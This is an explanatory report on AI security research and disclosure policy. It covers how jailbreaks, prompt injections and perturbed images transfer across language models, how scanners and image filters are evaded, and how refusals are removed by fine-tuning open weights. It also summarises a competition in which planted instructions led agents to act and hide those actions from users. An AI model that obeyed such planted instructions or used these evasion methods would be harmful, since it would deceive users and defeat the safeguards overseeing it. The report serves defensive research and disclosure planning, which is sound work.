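Attacks can transfer much more often when they don't have to overcome refusal. Some companies use language models to scan code for security flaws before accepting it. In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) used a version of GCG to build strings that make a scanner label flawed code as safe. They built the strings on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open-weight coding model, and put them in places such as comments and variable names, where the text shouldn't change what the program does.

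The test set contained 5,000 flawed functions. In unaltered code, GPT-4o spotted 46% of the flaws and GPT-5-mini spotted 74%. Of the flaws each model spotted, at least one of five versions of the attack hid 87% from GPT-4o and 44% from GPT-5-mini. An attacker who tried all five versions could thus reduce GPT-4o's detection rate to about 6% and GPT-5-mini's to about 41%.

These results are fairly solid. The scanner has to answer with one of two labels, so no judge is needed to score it, and Sun and colleagues counted refusals and garbled answers as failed attacks. In their comparison, random text in comments hid 13% of flaws, while optimised text hid 92%, so clutter alone doesn't explain the effect. The main reservation is that an attack counts as successful if any of five tries works, and an attacker may get only one.

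Attacks that use altered images have the highest success rates on recent closed models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that a model would describe a different scene. They calculated the changes on three public versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, and changed each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 255. The attack succeeded 77% of the time on average across ten commercial models. Several of these have public weights, but the rates were at least as high for four that don't: 77% on GPT-5.4, 81% on Gemini 3.1, 82% on Claude 4.6 and 86% on Grok 4.3.

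"Success" here means that the model misread the picture. A language model compared the description of the altered image with a description of the intended scene, and a similarity score above 0.5 counted as a success. This is a much easier goal than a jailbreak, and it would be harmless in many uses, but not when a company relies on the model to screen images. Nie and colleagues tested screening with pictures of violence, illegal activity and similar content. GPT-5.5 flagged 76% of the originals and 9% of the altered versions, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from 66% to 1%. Letting GPT-5.5 reason for longer didn't help; in a test of image descriptions, the attack's success rate rose from 64% to 70%.

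Image *jailbreaks* transfer far less well. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a single image, built using the open-weight Qwen2-VL-7B, that was meant to make a model answer any harmful request sent with it. Three small commercial models, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, complied 32% of the time on average with the image and 20% with no attack. Images from two earlier methods lowered average compliance to 11% and 15%.

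Cui and colleagues left the most harmful requests out of the commercial tests, partly to avoid being banned by the companies. Leaving them out probably raised all the success rates. Images that make a model misdescribe a picture probably work more often than jailbreak images because they only have to fool the vision system, and different models' vision systems seem to represent pictures in similar ways. A jailbreak image must also stop the language model from refusing, and companies train against that directly.

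### From strong models to weak ones

Transfer also depends on which model an attack has already worked against. The best evidence comes from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In it, 464 people wrote attacks and made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions that an agent would obey and, in most scenarios, conceal from its user. They succeeded 8,648 times, with rates from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

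The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models from the competition and two others. The 44 attacks in this sample that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model and one of the easiest targets, never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the more vulnerable models, they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 succeeded 1% to 5% of the time on Opus 4.5 and more than 10% of the time on every other model.

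This pattern matters for open-weight research because open-weight models are often the weaker ones. Most attacks that succeed on an easy model presumably exploit behavior that better-trained models no longer show. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' results fit this explanation if gpt-oss-120b is a relatively hard target. There is some sign that it is, since handwritten jailbreaks got a nearly complete harmful answer from it on only 8% of requests. An attack that breaks a well-defended open-weight model should therefore transfer more widely than one that breaks Vicuna.

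Dziemian and colleagues give several reasons to treat their results with caution. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which may inflate the transfer rates. Some attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model they had originally beaten. A few skilled participants also had a large influence on the results. One wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Because people wrote the attacks, the results may not apply to suffixes that a program has fitted to one model's weights.

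### What distorts the figures

One problem is that lenient judges can inflate reported success rates. In the June 2026 prompt-injection study, the researchers had GPT-5-mini judge whether each attack had succeeded, then compared its verdicts with the results of a program that checked what the agent had done. GPT-5-mini identified every real success but also counted many failures as successes. Of the attacks it scored as successful, only 52% had worked on Qwen3-4B and only 29% on GPT-5. Relying on that judge would have produced a reported success rate for GPT-5 more than three times the true one.

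That judge scored only the agent's first response, so it was often measuring an apparent intention to obey. Judging is even harder in jailbreak research, because no program can check whether instructions for something harmful would work. The error is also likely to be worst for the most robust models, because when real successes are rare, even a few failed attacks misjudged as successes can outnumber them.

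The way successes are counted can change a result just as much. TAP succeeded in 4.7% of individual attempts on GPT-5, but over four separate runs it succeeded at least once on 30% of the task combinations. The lower figure is better for estimating how often a single planted email would work, and the higher one for estimating what an attacker could eventually do with repeated attempts.

Testing on old models is a more avoidable problem. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved on GCG and built a suffix on Vicuna-7B that worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 30% for GCG. The same suffix worked on only 8% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, 6% to Gemini 1.5 and 4% to Gemini 2. People confirmed the successes, so lenient judging can't explain the 82%. The test included the 25 requests used to build the suffix, which helps the attack a little. The only high rate is for a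 model from the generation that Vicuna imitated, so a reader who sees just the 82% would badly overestimate the danger in 2026.

The most recent closed models covered here are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which Nie and colleagues tested only with images. The most recent model tested with text is Claude Opus 4.7. Developers have since released stronger models, and attacks may succeed more or less often on those.

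Researchers usually test a model through a programming interface, while most people use a product with other safeguards. Outsiders often can't tell which part of a system stopped an attack. Lian and colleagues say that Azure's filter often caught harmful answers after GPT-5 had begun to write them, and they conclude that their attack had worked on the model itself. But the error message they print gives the prompt as the reason for the block, so the filter may have stopped some requests before GPT-5 wrote anything.

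An attack success rate for a bare model overstates what an attacker can get from a well-filtered product, while a low rate for the product may hide a vulnerable model that other customers can reach without the same filter. Attackers in Dziemian and colleagues' competition also had the advantage of being able to read the agent's whole previous conversation and knowing exactly which action to aim for. The researchers treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn.

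### What closed developers can act on

The table lists the main transfer results from 2026 with what each study counted as success.

| Study | Attack built on | Commercial targets | Success rate | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | Agent carried out the planted instruction |
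| Lian and colleagues | Models such as Vicuna | GPT-5 | 18.7% (GCG: 0%) | Harmful reply |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5; Claude Opus 4.7 | 70%; 17.5% | Nearly complete harmful answer, best 40 attacks only |
| Xu and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo; Gemini 2 | 82%; 4% | Harmful reply, with human confirmation |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | GPT-4o; GPT-5-mini | 87%; 44% | Any of five versions hid a flaw the model had spotted |
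| Nie and colleagues | Three CLIP models | Ten commercial models | 77% | Model described the wrong scene |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | Three small commercial models | 32% (no attack: 20%) | Harmful reply |

An attack is most useful to the developer of a closed model if someone has already run it on the current version. For example, OpenAI could replay each of the 28 conversations that worked on GPT-5, see which safeguard failed and check later whether a change had helped. A report of such an attack is much more useful if it includes the model version, the date and how the researcher accessed the model. It should also include how many repeats succeeded and whether the model complies with the plain request anyway. Without those last two facts, the developer can't distinguish an attack from ordinary variation.

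An attack that someone has tried only on a small open-weight model is much less useful to a closed developer. If it is a GCG suffix, it probably won't work on a leading closed model, so there is little reason to delay publication for that developer's sake. The competition's organisers acted on similar reasoning when they published 95 attacks that had beaten Qwen but failed on every closed model, and gave each participating company the attacks on its own models. But companies that fine-tuned their product from a public base model have good reason to want a warning even if nobody has tested the attack on their product, because Tan and colleagues' suffixes often carried over from base to product.

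An attack that beats one of the most robust models should be reported to other developers too. Judging by the competition, it has roughly even odds or better of working on most other models, including ones the researcher never tried. Developers with the weakest models have the most to gain from an early warning, but the researcher may not think to contact them.

New methods are the hardest case, because a low transfer rate today is poor evidence about next year's rate. An earlier image attack fooled GPT-5.4 29% of the time, and Nie and colleagues raised that to 77% by changing only the search method, using the same three CLIP models and the same limit on changes to the picture. A closed-model developer that learns of such a method has no particular input to block, but it can run the method on its own model, using access to the weights that outside attackers lack, and find out how vulnerable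 the model is before anyone improves the transfer.

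## What can a developer fix after a report, and what cannot be fixed?

An embargo gives someone time to prepare a fix, so its value depends on what the fix can do. curl's version 8.4.0 removed the flaw for everyone who installed it. The developer of a closed AI model can respond to a reported jailbreak in several ways, some within a day or so, but most of these make the weakness harder to exploit and leave it in the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do very little about copies that people already have.

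### Repairing a closed model

The quickest response is to block the reported attack text. This blocks almost no harmless requests, because people with harmless questions don't type a gibberish suffix or somebody else's jailbreak. But an attacker can get round an exact match by changing a few words. A developer can widen the block with a pattern that matches any text of a similar form. In *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a language model wrote such patterns after seeing one example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. Further attacks of the same kinds then succeeded less than a fifteenth as often as before. But when the researchers varied the attacks, the patterns lost much more of their effect than a retrained filter did.

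Retraining a filter takes longer but covers more attacks. Many filters are classifiers, small models trained to sort harmful text from harmless text, and a developer can update one without changing the main model. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, does this for a filter its customers use. Staff confirm a new kind of attack and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and the system retrains the filter. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, while the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. In two months, the system produced filters good enough for Sangfor to release for 14 of 15 new threats, without staff having to take over. That count doesn't measure how well the filters worked once attackers had adapted.

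The main drawback of a classifier is that it blocks some harmless requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 10,000 is a jailbreak and that the classifier wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000. Even if it caught every jailbreak, it would block about ten harmless requests for each one. This is why *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) concludes that missed attacks and false alarms must both be extremely rare before a classifier is practical. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a classifier adapted to new waves of attacks in a median of two training steps. It then scored 85% on familiar prompts, compared with 80% for the best rival, on a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms. Even 85% probably leaves too many errors for a busy service. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, a classifier trained on one month of data got worse over the next nine months as jailbreaks changed, although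 regular retraining helped it keep up.

Retraining the main model can reduce the weakness itself and protects customers who use the model without a filter. Ming and colleagues give its expense as a reason companies rely on separate filters. It is also hard to predict how much retraining will fix, and it can damage the model's answers to harmless prompts, as one version of Wertheizer and colleagues' training did. Peng and colleagues note that people have publicly broken even some of the best training defences within hours of their release. Going back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is much faster but helps only if that version lacks the flaw.

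A company can also act against the attacker, by checking who its customers are and suspending accounts that break its rules. A suspension takes effect immediately, whatever the attack method, and doesn't cause other users' requests to be refused. But the weakness remains, and the person may open another account. Suspensions are least effective against someone who has developed an attack on an open-weight surrogate and needs only a few attempts. Companies may ban researchers by mistake, a risk that led Cui and colleagues to limit their tests.

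### A few examples or long-term work?

Google does not think disclosure programmes are the right way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave, who runs the AI-testing nonprofit FAR.AI, quote and reject this position in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). They reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

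Experiments by Peng and colleagues directly test that reply. The researchers protected GPT-4o and two small open-weight models with a filter that checked each prompt. For each kind of jailbreak, they took a single example, had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations, and retrained the filter on the results. On average, this cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and of altered versions by 93.6%. When the researchers trained the filter on the original examples alone, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% when they used all the imitations.

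Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly. Peng and colleagues accept that this is partly because the harmless prompts used for training and for measurement came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. Such refusals could rise more for a service whose users ask different things.

These figures are impressive, but they cover a limited set of attacks. The researchers wrote the altered versions themselves, whereas a real attacker would look for gaps in the new filter. None of the six kinds was a gradient attack. A filter that rejects very improbable text should stop many GCG suffixes without needing any examples, but it would be much less effective against methods such as Lian and colleagues', which keep the added text readable. A filter that checks only text would also miss the altered images that fooled many commercial models. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that responding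 quickly helps little if a single harmful answer is enough to cause a disaster.

The later evidence mostly favours Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Sangfor's system does in production roughly what the 2024 experiments did in the laboratory, though it needs 30 examples instead of one. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost to an attacker of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one for either would cost more than $14,000. It also says that every weakness it found belonged to a known class with an existing defence. If so, Google could have fixed at least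 some of Gemini's weaknesses without waiting for new research.

Some of the same evidence supports Google. FAR.AI says the strongest safeguards it tested took more than a year of steady investment, so a developer without good filters can't acquire them during an embargo. Good filters don't stop every attack either, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave also runs the organisation that produced the leaderboard, so the leaderboard isn't an independent check on his argument.

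The two sides seem to mean different things by a fix. Google is right that nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks quickly, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave are also right that a developer with a working filter can often block a reported class of attack quickly. The filter is the fix that matters for an embargo. Google's argument is therefore a poor reason to turn reports away, though it is a better reason not to extend an embargo until the model itself is immune, which may never happen. The experiments also suggest that a private report should include working attack texts, even if the researcher never publishes them, because a filter learns from examples.

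### Why nobody can patch a released copy

Copies of an open-weight model run without any contact with the developer, which can publish corrected files but can't replace the old ones.

The curl project can't force anyone to upgrade either, but its flaw endangered the people running curl, so they had a good reason to install version 8.4.0. A jailbreak mostly endangers other people, and the person who would have to install a more resistant model may be the one who wants the harmful answer.

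Anyone who runs their own copy of the model can leave out any filter. The developer can't suspend them for misuse because it doesn't see their prompts.

Users can also train the refusals away. Casper and colleagues say that enough training can do this to any model, so a developer can only hope to make it too much trouble.

### How easily the safeguards come off

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, suggests that tampering with open-weight models takes little trouble at present. The researchers tested 21 models against nine kinds of tampering, most of which involved further training on either harmful or harmless data. For each pairing of model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth.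 Without that limit, a ruined model could count as a dangerous one. When the researchers maximised harm alone, for instance, Qwen3-8B's score on the test fell from 59% to 18%.

An automated judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 on how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, and the models with seven or eight billion parameters and no special defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. Training on harmless data also raised the scores, but by less, so a company can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to.

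Five of the 21 models were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The most successful defence, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the hardened model got about 18% on the knowledge test, compared with 45% for the original. Hossain and colleagues also hardened three models themselves, using seven published defences. No defence withstood the full range of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Some did better against a deliberately weak attack, and one of these, after tuning, cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might therefore stop people with little data or patience.

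The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, a press release about the study, makes the sample sound more impressive than it was. The main tests stopped at eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In shorter tests, the researchers found models with 32 and 70 billion parameters about as easy to alter, so size doesn't seem to offer much protection. More importantly, the study covered only defences that teach a model to refuse, and did not test models whose developers had kept dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

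Keeping a jailbreak secret may still stop people who can type a prompt but can't fine-tune a model, and there are many more of them than people who can fine-tune.

### The test of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API on 23 October 2026, with the weights due by 4 November (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). FAR.AI published a test of the model on 9 November. The model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% under an attack that reused the same short text every time (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*).

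FAR.AI had set out its disclosure policy in May, at the end of a similar test of another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) say in *Security Stress Test* that the organisation tells developers about flaws they can patch, and shares unpatched or unpatchable ones with the wider community. Both parts of the policy apply to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot could add a filter to its own service, which is a reason to tell the company first. There is also a reason to tell everyone, because Moonshot could do nothing about downloaded copies.

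When a report is made matters more here than whether it is private or public. If Moonshot had received a report before releasing the weights, it might have delayed the release or improved the model's training first. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing open-weight models in stages, largely because a period of limited access lets a developer find problems while it can still change what it releases. The twelve days Moonshot planned were probably too few for outsiders to test the model and for the company to retrain it.

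### What a report can still achieve

A report on an open-weight model is most likely to produce a quick fix at the companies that host it. Kimi K3, on which K3.1 Pro builds, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so most people will have to use the model through a host. Like the developer of a closed model, a host can block texts, update filters and suspend accounts. FAR.AI ran all its attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official interface, where they succeeded 98% to 100% of the time, so DeepSeek could have reduced those rates without changing the weights. An attacker can switch to a host with weaker filters, but that takes some effort.

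Companies that build products on an open-weight model, like curl's users, also benefit from a warning. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models for the technology company Cisco. Attacks in a single message succeeded 13% of the time on average. Attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 64% of the time on average, ranging from 26% for a small Google model to 93% for Mistral Large 2. Cisco sells products that defend against such attacks, and it used a language model to judge success, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The paper's more useful finding is that developers such as Meta expect those who build on their models to add their own safeguards, which builders can't do well if they don't know how the model fails.

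A researcher can privately warn a few large hosts of an open-weight model, but nobody has a list of everyone who has built something on it. Warning all of them means warning the public, including potential attackers. An embargo that keeps the flaw from attackers therefore also keeps it from most of the people who could defend against it. A public warning that describes the failure but leaves out the attack text partly solves this problem.

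The developer's remaining option is to improve the next version, but a report doesn't guarantee that it will. One of the attacks that broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro was an unmodified jailbreak that somebody had written for DeepSeek-V3.2 and posted on social media.

A new version also lets the developer remove dangerous knowledge, which is harder for users to restore than refusals are to undo. Before releasing K3.1 Pro, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data. The model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without those cuts. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the cuts offset only a small part of the new model's gain in hacking ability. Casper and colleagues report that such filtering has worked better for whole scientific fields, including topics related to biological weapons, than for general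 tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. Hacking knowledge may be especially hard to filter because defenders need much of it too. A developer may also not discover that its filtering was poor until the end of a long training run.

A better version could therefore take many months, and the old one would remain in use after that. Keeping a flaw secret for that long would leave hosts and builders exposed, and anyone who preferred the old model would still have no corrected copy of it.

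| Finding | Fix for a closed model | Fix for an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A specific attack text | Block the text and similar ones | Hosts and builders can block it; private copies stay exposed |
| A general attack method | Generate examples and retrain the filter; retrain the model later | Hosts and builders can update their filters; the developer can train the next version to resist it |
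| A failure in one version of a product | Correct the filter, restore an earlier version or withdraw the model | Hosts can switch versions; others have to choose to |
| A way to remove safeguards by changing the weights | Keep the weights private and restrict any fine-tuning service | None for released copies; leave dangerous material out of the next model's training data |

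## How does software disclosure work, and do deadlines help?

A researcher who reports a software flaw commonly gives the vendor 90 days to fix it before publishing. Nobody calculated that number, and Google (2015), whose researchers helped make it standard, described it as "middle-of-the-road". In November 2026, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter windows. A deadline is worth having if it makes vendors work faster, or if somebody else is likely to find the flaw before the vendor fixes it. Researchers have tried to measure both, though often with old or incomplete data.

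### From secrecy to a date

CERT/CC was founded in 1988 after the Morris worm, one of the first programs to spread by itself across the internet, disabled thousands of computers. People reported software flaws to CERT/CC, which told the vendors and published an advisory once there was a fix. A flaw could stay secret for years if the vendor never fixed it. From 1993, researchers who had lost patience with this could post to Bugtraq, a mailing list that published full details of flaws, sometimes before the vendor knew about them. Supporters of this "full disclosure" argued that attackers often knew about the flaws already and that only publicity made vendors act.

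Vendors replied that the postings helped attackers who could never have found the flaws themselves. Some also threatened or took legal action. Hewlett-Packard threatened a research group with US copyright law in 2002 over an attack on its Unix system, and Cisco went to court in 2005 after Michael Lynn described a flaw in its routers at a conference.

By then CERT/CC had moved closer to the researchers' position. In 2000 it announced that it would normally publish vulnerabilities 45 days after a report, whether or not a fix was ready. Microsoft condemned full disclosure as "information anarchy" in 2001. In 2010 it replaced the term "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible, with "coordinated disclosure".

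Two international standards describe the vendor's side of disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers dealings with outsiders, such as receiving reports and publishing advisories, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how the vendor investigates a report and prepares a fix internally. Neither sets how long a researcher must wait before publishing, so researchers have had to choose their own deadlines.

### Project Zero's 90 days

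Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, including its own. Project Zero (2019) says its researchers had previously spent more than a decade letting vendors decide when a flaw would be made public. Many flaws took over six months to fix, and some were never fixed. The team calls that arrangement "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", although many people now also use the term for disclosure with fixed deadlines.

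Project Zero has changed its rule several times.

| From | When Project Zero publishes |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 90 days after the report, or sooner if there is a fix |
| 2015 | Up to 14 days later if a fix is about to appear |
| 2020 | After the full 90 days by default, even if the vendor finishes early |
| 2021 | 30 days after a fix, if the vendor meets the deadline; otherwise at the deadline |
| 2025 | As before, but it names the affected product within about a week of the report |
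| November 2026 | 90 days after the report, fixed or not |
| 2 February 2027 | 60 days after the report |
| 3 January 2028 | 30 days after the report |

Most of the early changes gave vendors or users more time. The 14-day extension covered cases such as a monthly update due two days after the deadline. The team began waiting the full 90 days in 2020, hoping for more thorough patches and for more users to install them, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. The extra 30 days added in 2021 gave users time to update before the team published the details.

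The 2025 change addressed a different delay. When a phone maker uses a driver written by a chip company, its customers stay exposed until it adds the chip company's fix to its own software. Willis (2025) hoped that an early public notice, without technical details, would prompt phone makers and similar companies to ask about the fix.

### What the law requires

Researchers and vendors follow most of these practices voluntarily, but the European Union has made some of the vendor's part compulsory. The Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, sets rules for manufacturers of most hardware and software sold in the EU, but not for when outside researchers publish. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and make a final report within 14 days of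 having a remedy. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. They must fix flaws without delay, publish information about the flaws they have fixed, and supply free security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years.

Chinese law restricts how researchers disclose flaws. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), rules in force since September 2021 require vendors to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also bar researchers from publishing details before a fix is available, and from sharing them with any foreign organisation except the vendor. A researcher bound by these rules couldn't publish when a vendor misses the deadline, as Project Zero threatens to do.

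### Do vendors work faster?

The best-known evidence that publicity makes vendors patch faster comes from Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), who compiled patch times from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus. Once a flaw was public, a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. But the study measured the response to publication itself, not to a deadline three months away. Flaws that become public early may also differ from the rest in ways that the records don't capture.

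Publication can also lead to more attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) counted attacks on honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to be attacked. When a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. Attackers had presumably learned about the flaw from the patch or its announcement. People who install updates late are therefore exposed even if the researcher publishes nothing.

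Project Zero's own record looks impressive. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws it counted in time. Of the 1,927 flaws counted since the 14-day extension became available in February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. The team published the remaining 60 without a fix. In a smaller sample, Schoen (2022) found that the average fix time fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 for those reported in 2021.

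These numbers don't show how much of the improvement the deadline caused. There is no comparison group of similar flaws without a deadline, and Schoen warns that the averages could shift because researchers chose different targets. Schoen also suspects that vendors treat Project Zero's reports with unusual urgency, so a less famous researcher might get a slower response. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of reports without a deadline. This delays the other reports and improves Project Zero's figures, even if the vendor fixes no more flaws than before.

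Even so, a deadline probably helps. The contrast with the team's earlier experience is large, and one vendor responded 40% faster to reports on the same product over seven years. It is harder to say whether 90 days works better than 60 or 120, because nobody seems to have randomly assigned deadlines to comparable flaws.

Project Zero also argues that the few flaws it publishes without a fix give attackers little help. Its reports usually describe only one of the flaws an attacker would need to combine, and anyone able to do the rest could probably find another way in. This argument is weaker now that AI can do much of the remaining work, and it applies poorly to jailbreak text, which works when pasted into a model.

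### The arithmetic of an embargo

The case for hurrying also depends on the rate of rediscovery, which is how often somebody else independently finds the same flaw. Two studies from 2017 give very different rates. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, at the research organisation RAND, studied a private collection of about 200 exploits for flaws that vendors hadn't known about. They estimated that outsiders rediscovered 5.7% of such flaws in a year. *SoK*, a 2026 review of AI and vulnerability research by Lbath, Suri and colleagues, still cites that figure. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws in products such as web browsers and Android. They counted flaws that more than one person had reported, and estimated yearly rediscovery at 15% to 20%.

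The difference is not surprising, because people who collect secret exploits want flaws that others will miss, while people who report bugs in popular browsers often search the same places. Neither study directly measured how often attackers find a flaw during an embargo, which is the number needed to set a disclosure policy.

If a fraction *r* of flaws is rediscovered each year at a steady rate, the chance that someone rediscovers a particular flaw within *T* days is

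*P*(*T*) = 1 − (1 − *r*)^(*T*/365)

The term 1 − *r* is the chance that nobody else finds the flaw in a year, and the exponent adjusts it to the length of the embargo. The last row of the table is hypothetical and assumes that others find half of all flaws within 60 days, equivalent to a yearly rate of more than 98%.

| Assumed rediscovery | 30 days | 45 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% a year | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
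| 20% a year | 1.8% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| Half within 60 days (hypothetical) | 29% | 41% | 65% |

At RAND's rate, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 30 avoids about one rediscovery per hundred flaws, which is a small gain if the vendor needs the time. At the hypothetical rate, the same cut avoids about 36 per hundred, and a 90-day embargo would usually fail to keep the flaw secret.

The steady rate is a simplification. In the study by Herr, Schneier and Morris, people rediscovered about 14% of Android flaws within 60 days, whereas a steady rate of 20% a year would give less than 4%. Rediscoveries may cluster because researchers try the same new tool or read the same article. Where they do, the table understates the early risk, even without accounting for AI.

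A shorter embargo makes people safer only if the vendor fixes the flaw sooner or users can protect themselves before the fix, for instance by switching off the affected feature. If Project Zero publishes on day 30 instead of day 90 and the vendor still needs until day 90, attackers who might not have known about the flaw have up to 60 days to exploit it.

### Why the windows are getting shorter

Anthropic uses its Claude models to find flaws in other people's software, mostly open-source projects. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest. The change applies to flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027 and generally doesn't cover outsiders' reports about its own products.

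Anthropic's explanation is essentially the one in the last row of the table. The company says that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, and that it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but it gives no rate. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7% or even 20% a year, the change would prevent very few rediscoveries, so Anthropic must believe that the rate is now much higher or that fixes have become much easier to produce.

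Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, makes a similar case for Project Zero's new schedule. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it expects the same tools to help attackers. Silvanovich says Project Zero dropped the 30 days it used to allow after a fix because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* still allows about 30 days between a patch and full technical details.

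The two policies also differ on severity. Anthropic gives less time for serious flaws, while Silvanovich argues that severity does not affect whether an attacker will find a flaw. That is true, but severity does affect how much harm follows if an attacker finds it. The disagreement has limited practical effect because Project Zero reports only fairly serious flaws.

There is some evidence of faster rediscovery, but it isn't conclusive. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The firm Calif found one with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the security company Wiz independently found both. One case can't establish a rate, but it shows that flaws important enough for a large coordinated response can be rediscovered.

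An experiment by the company Echo seems to suggest the opposite. Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 search the same code from three open-source projects. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that of 121 potential issues, only one was found by all three models, 20 were found by two, and 100 were found by a single model.

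That headline makes rediscovery sound rarer than it was. An embargo can fail if just one other person finds the flaw, so the 20 issues found by two models count too. The models made 143 finds in total (100 single finds, 40 from the shared pairs and three from the issue they all found), and in 30% of these (43), at least one other model had found the same issue. This figure comes from three deliberate searches of the same code, so it isn't comparable with a yearly rate across all software, and the issues were only "potential" ones, but it isn't evidence that rediscovery is negligible.

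AI agents may also need only a hint to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, a maintainer of the programming language OCaml, who used agents to find a flaw before the public patch "just by knowing roughly what it was about". This makes Project Zero's 2025 notices look a little riskier than Willis expected, though a notice that names only a product reveals less than a rough description of the flaw.

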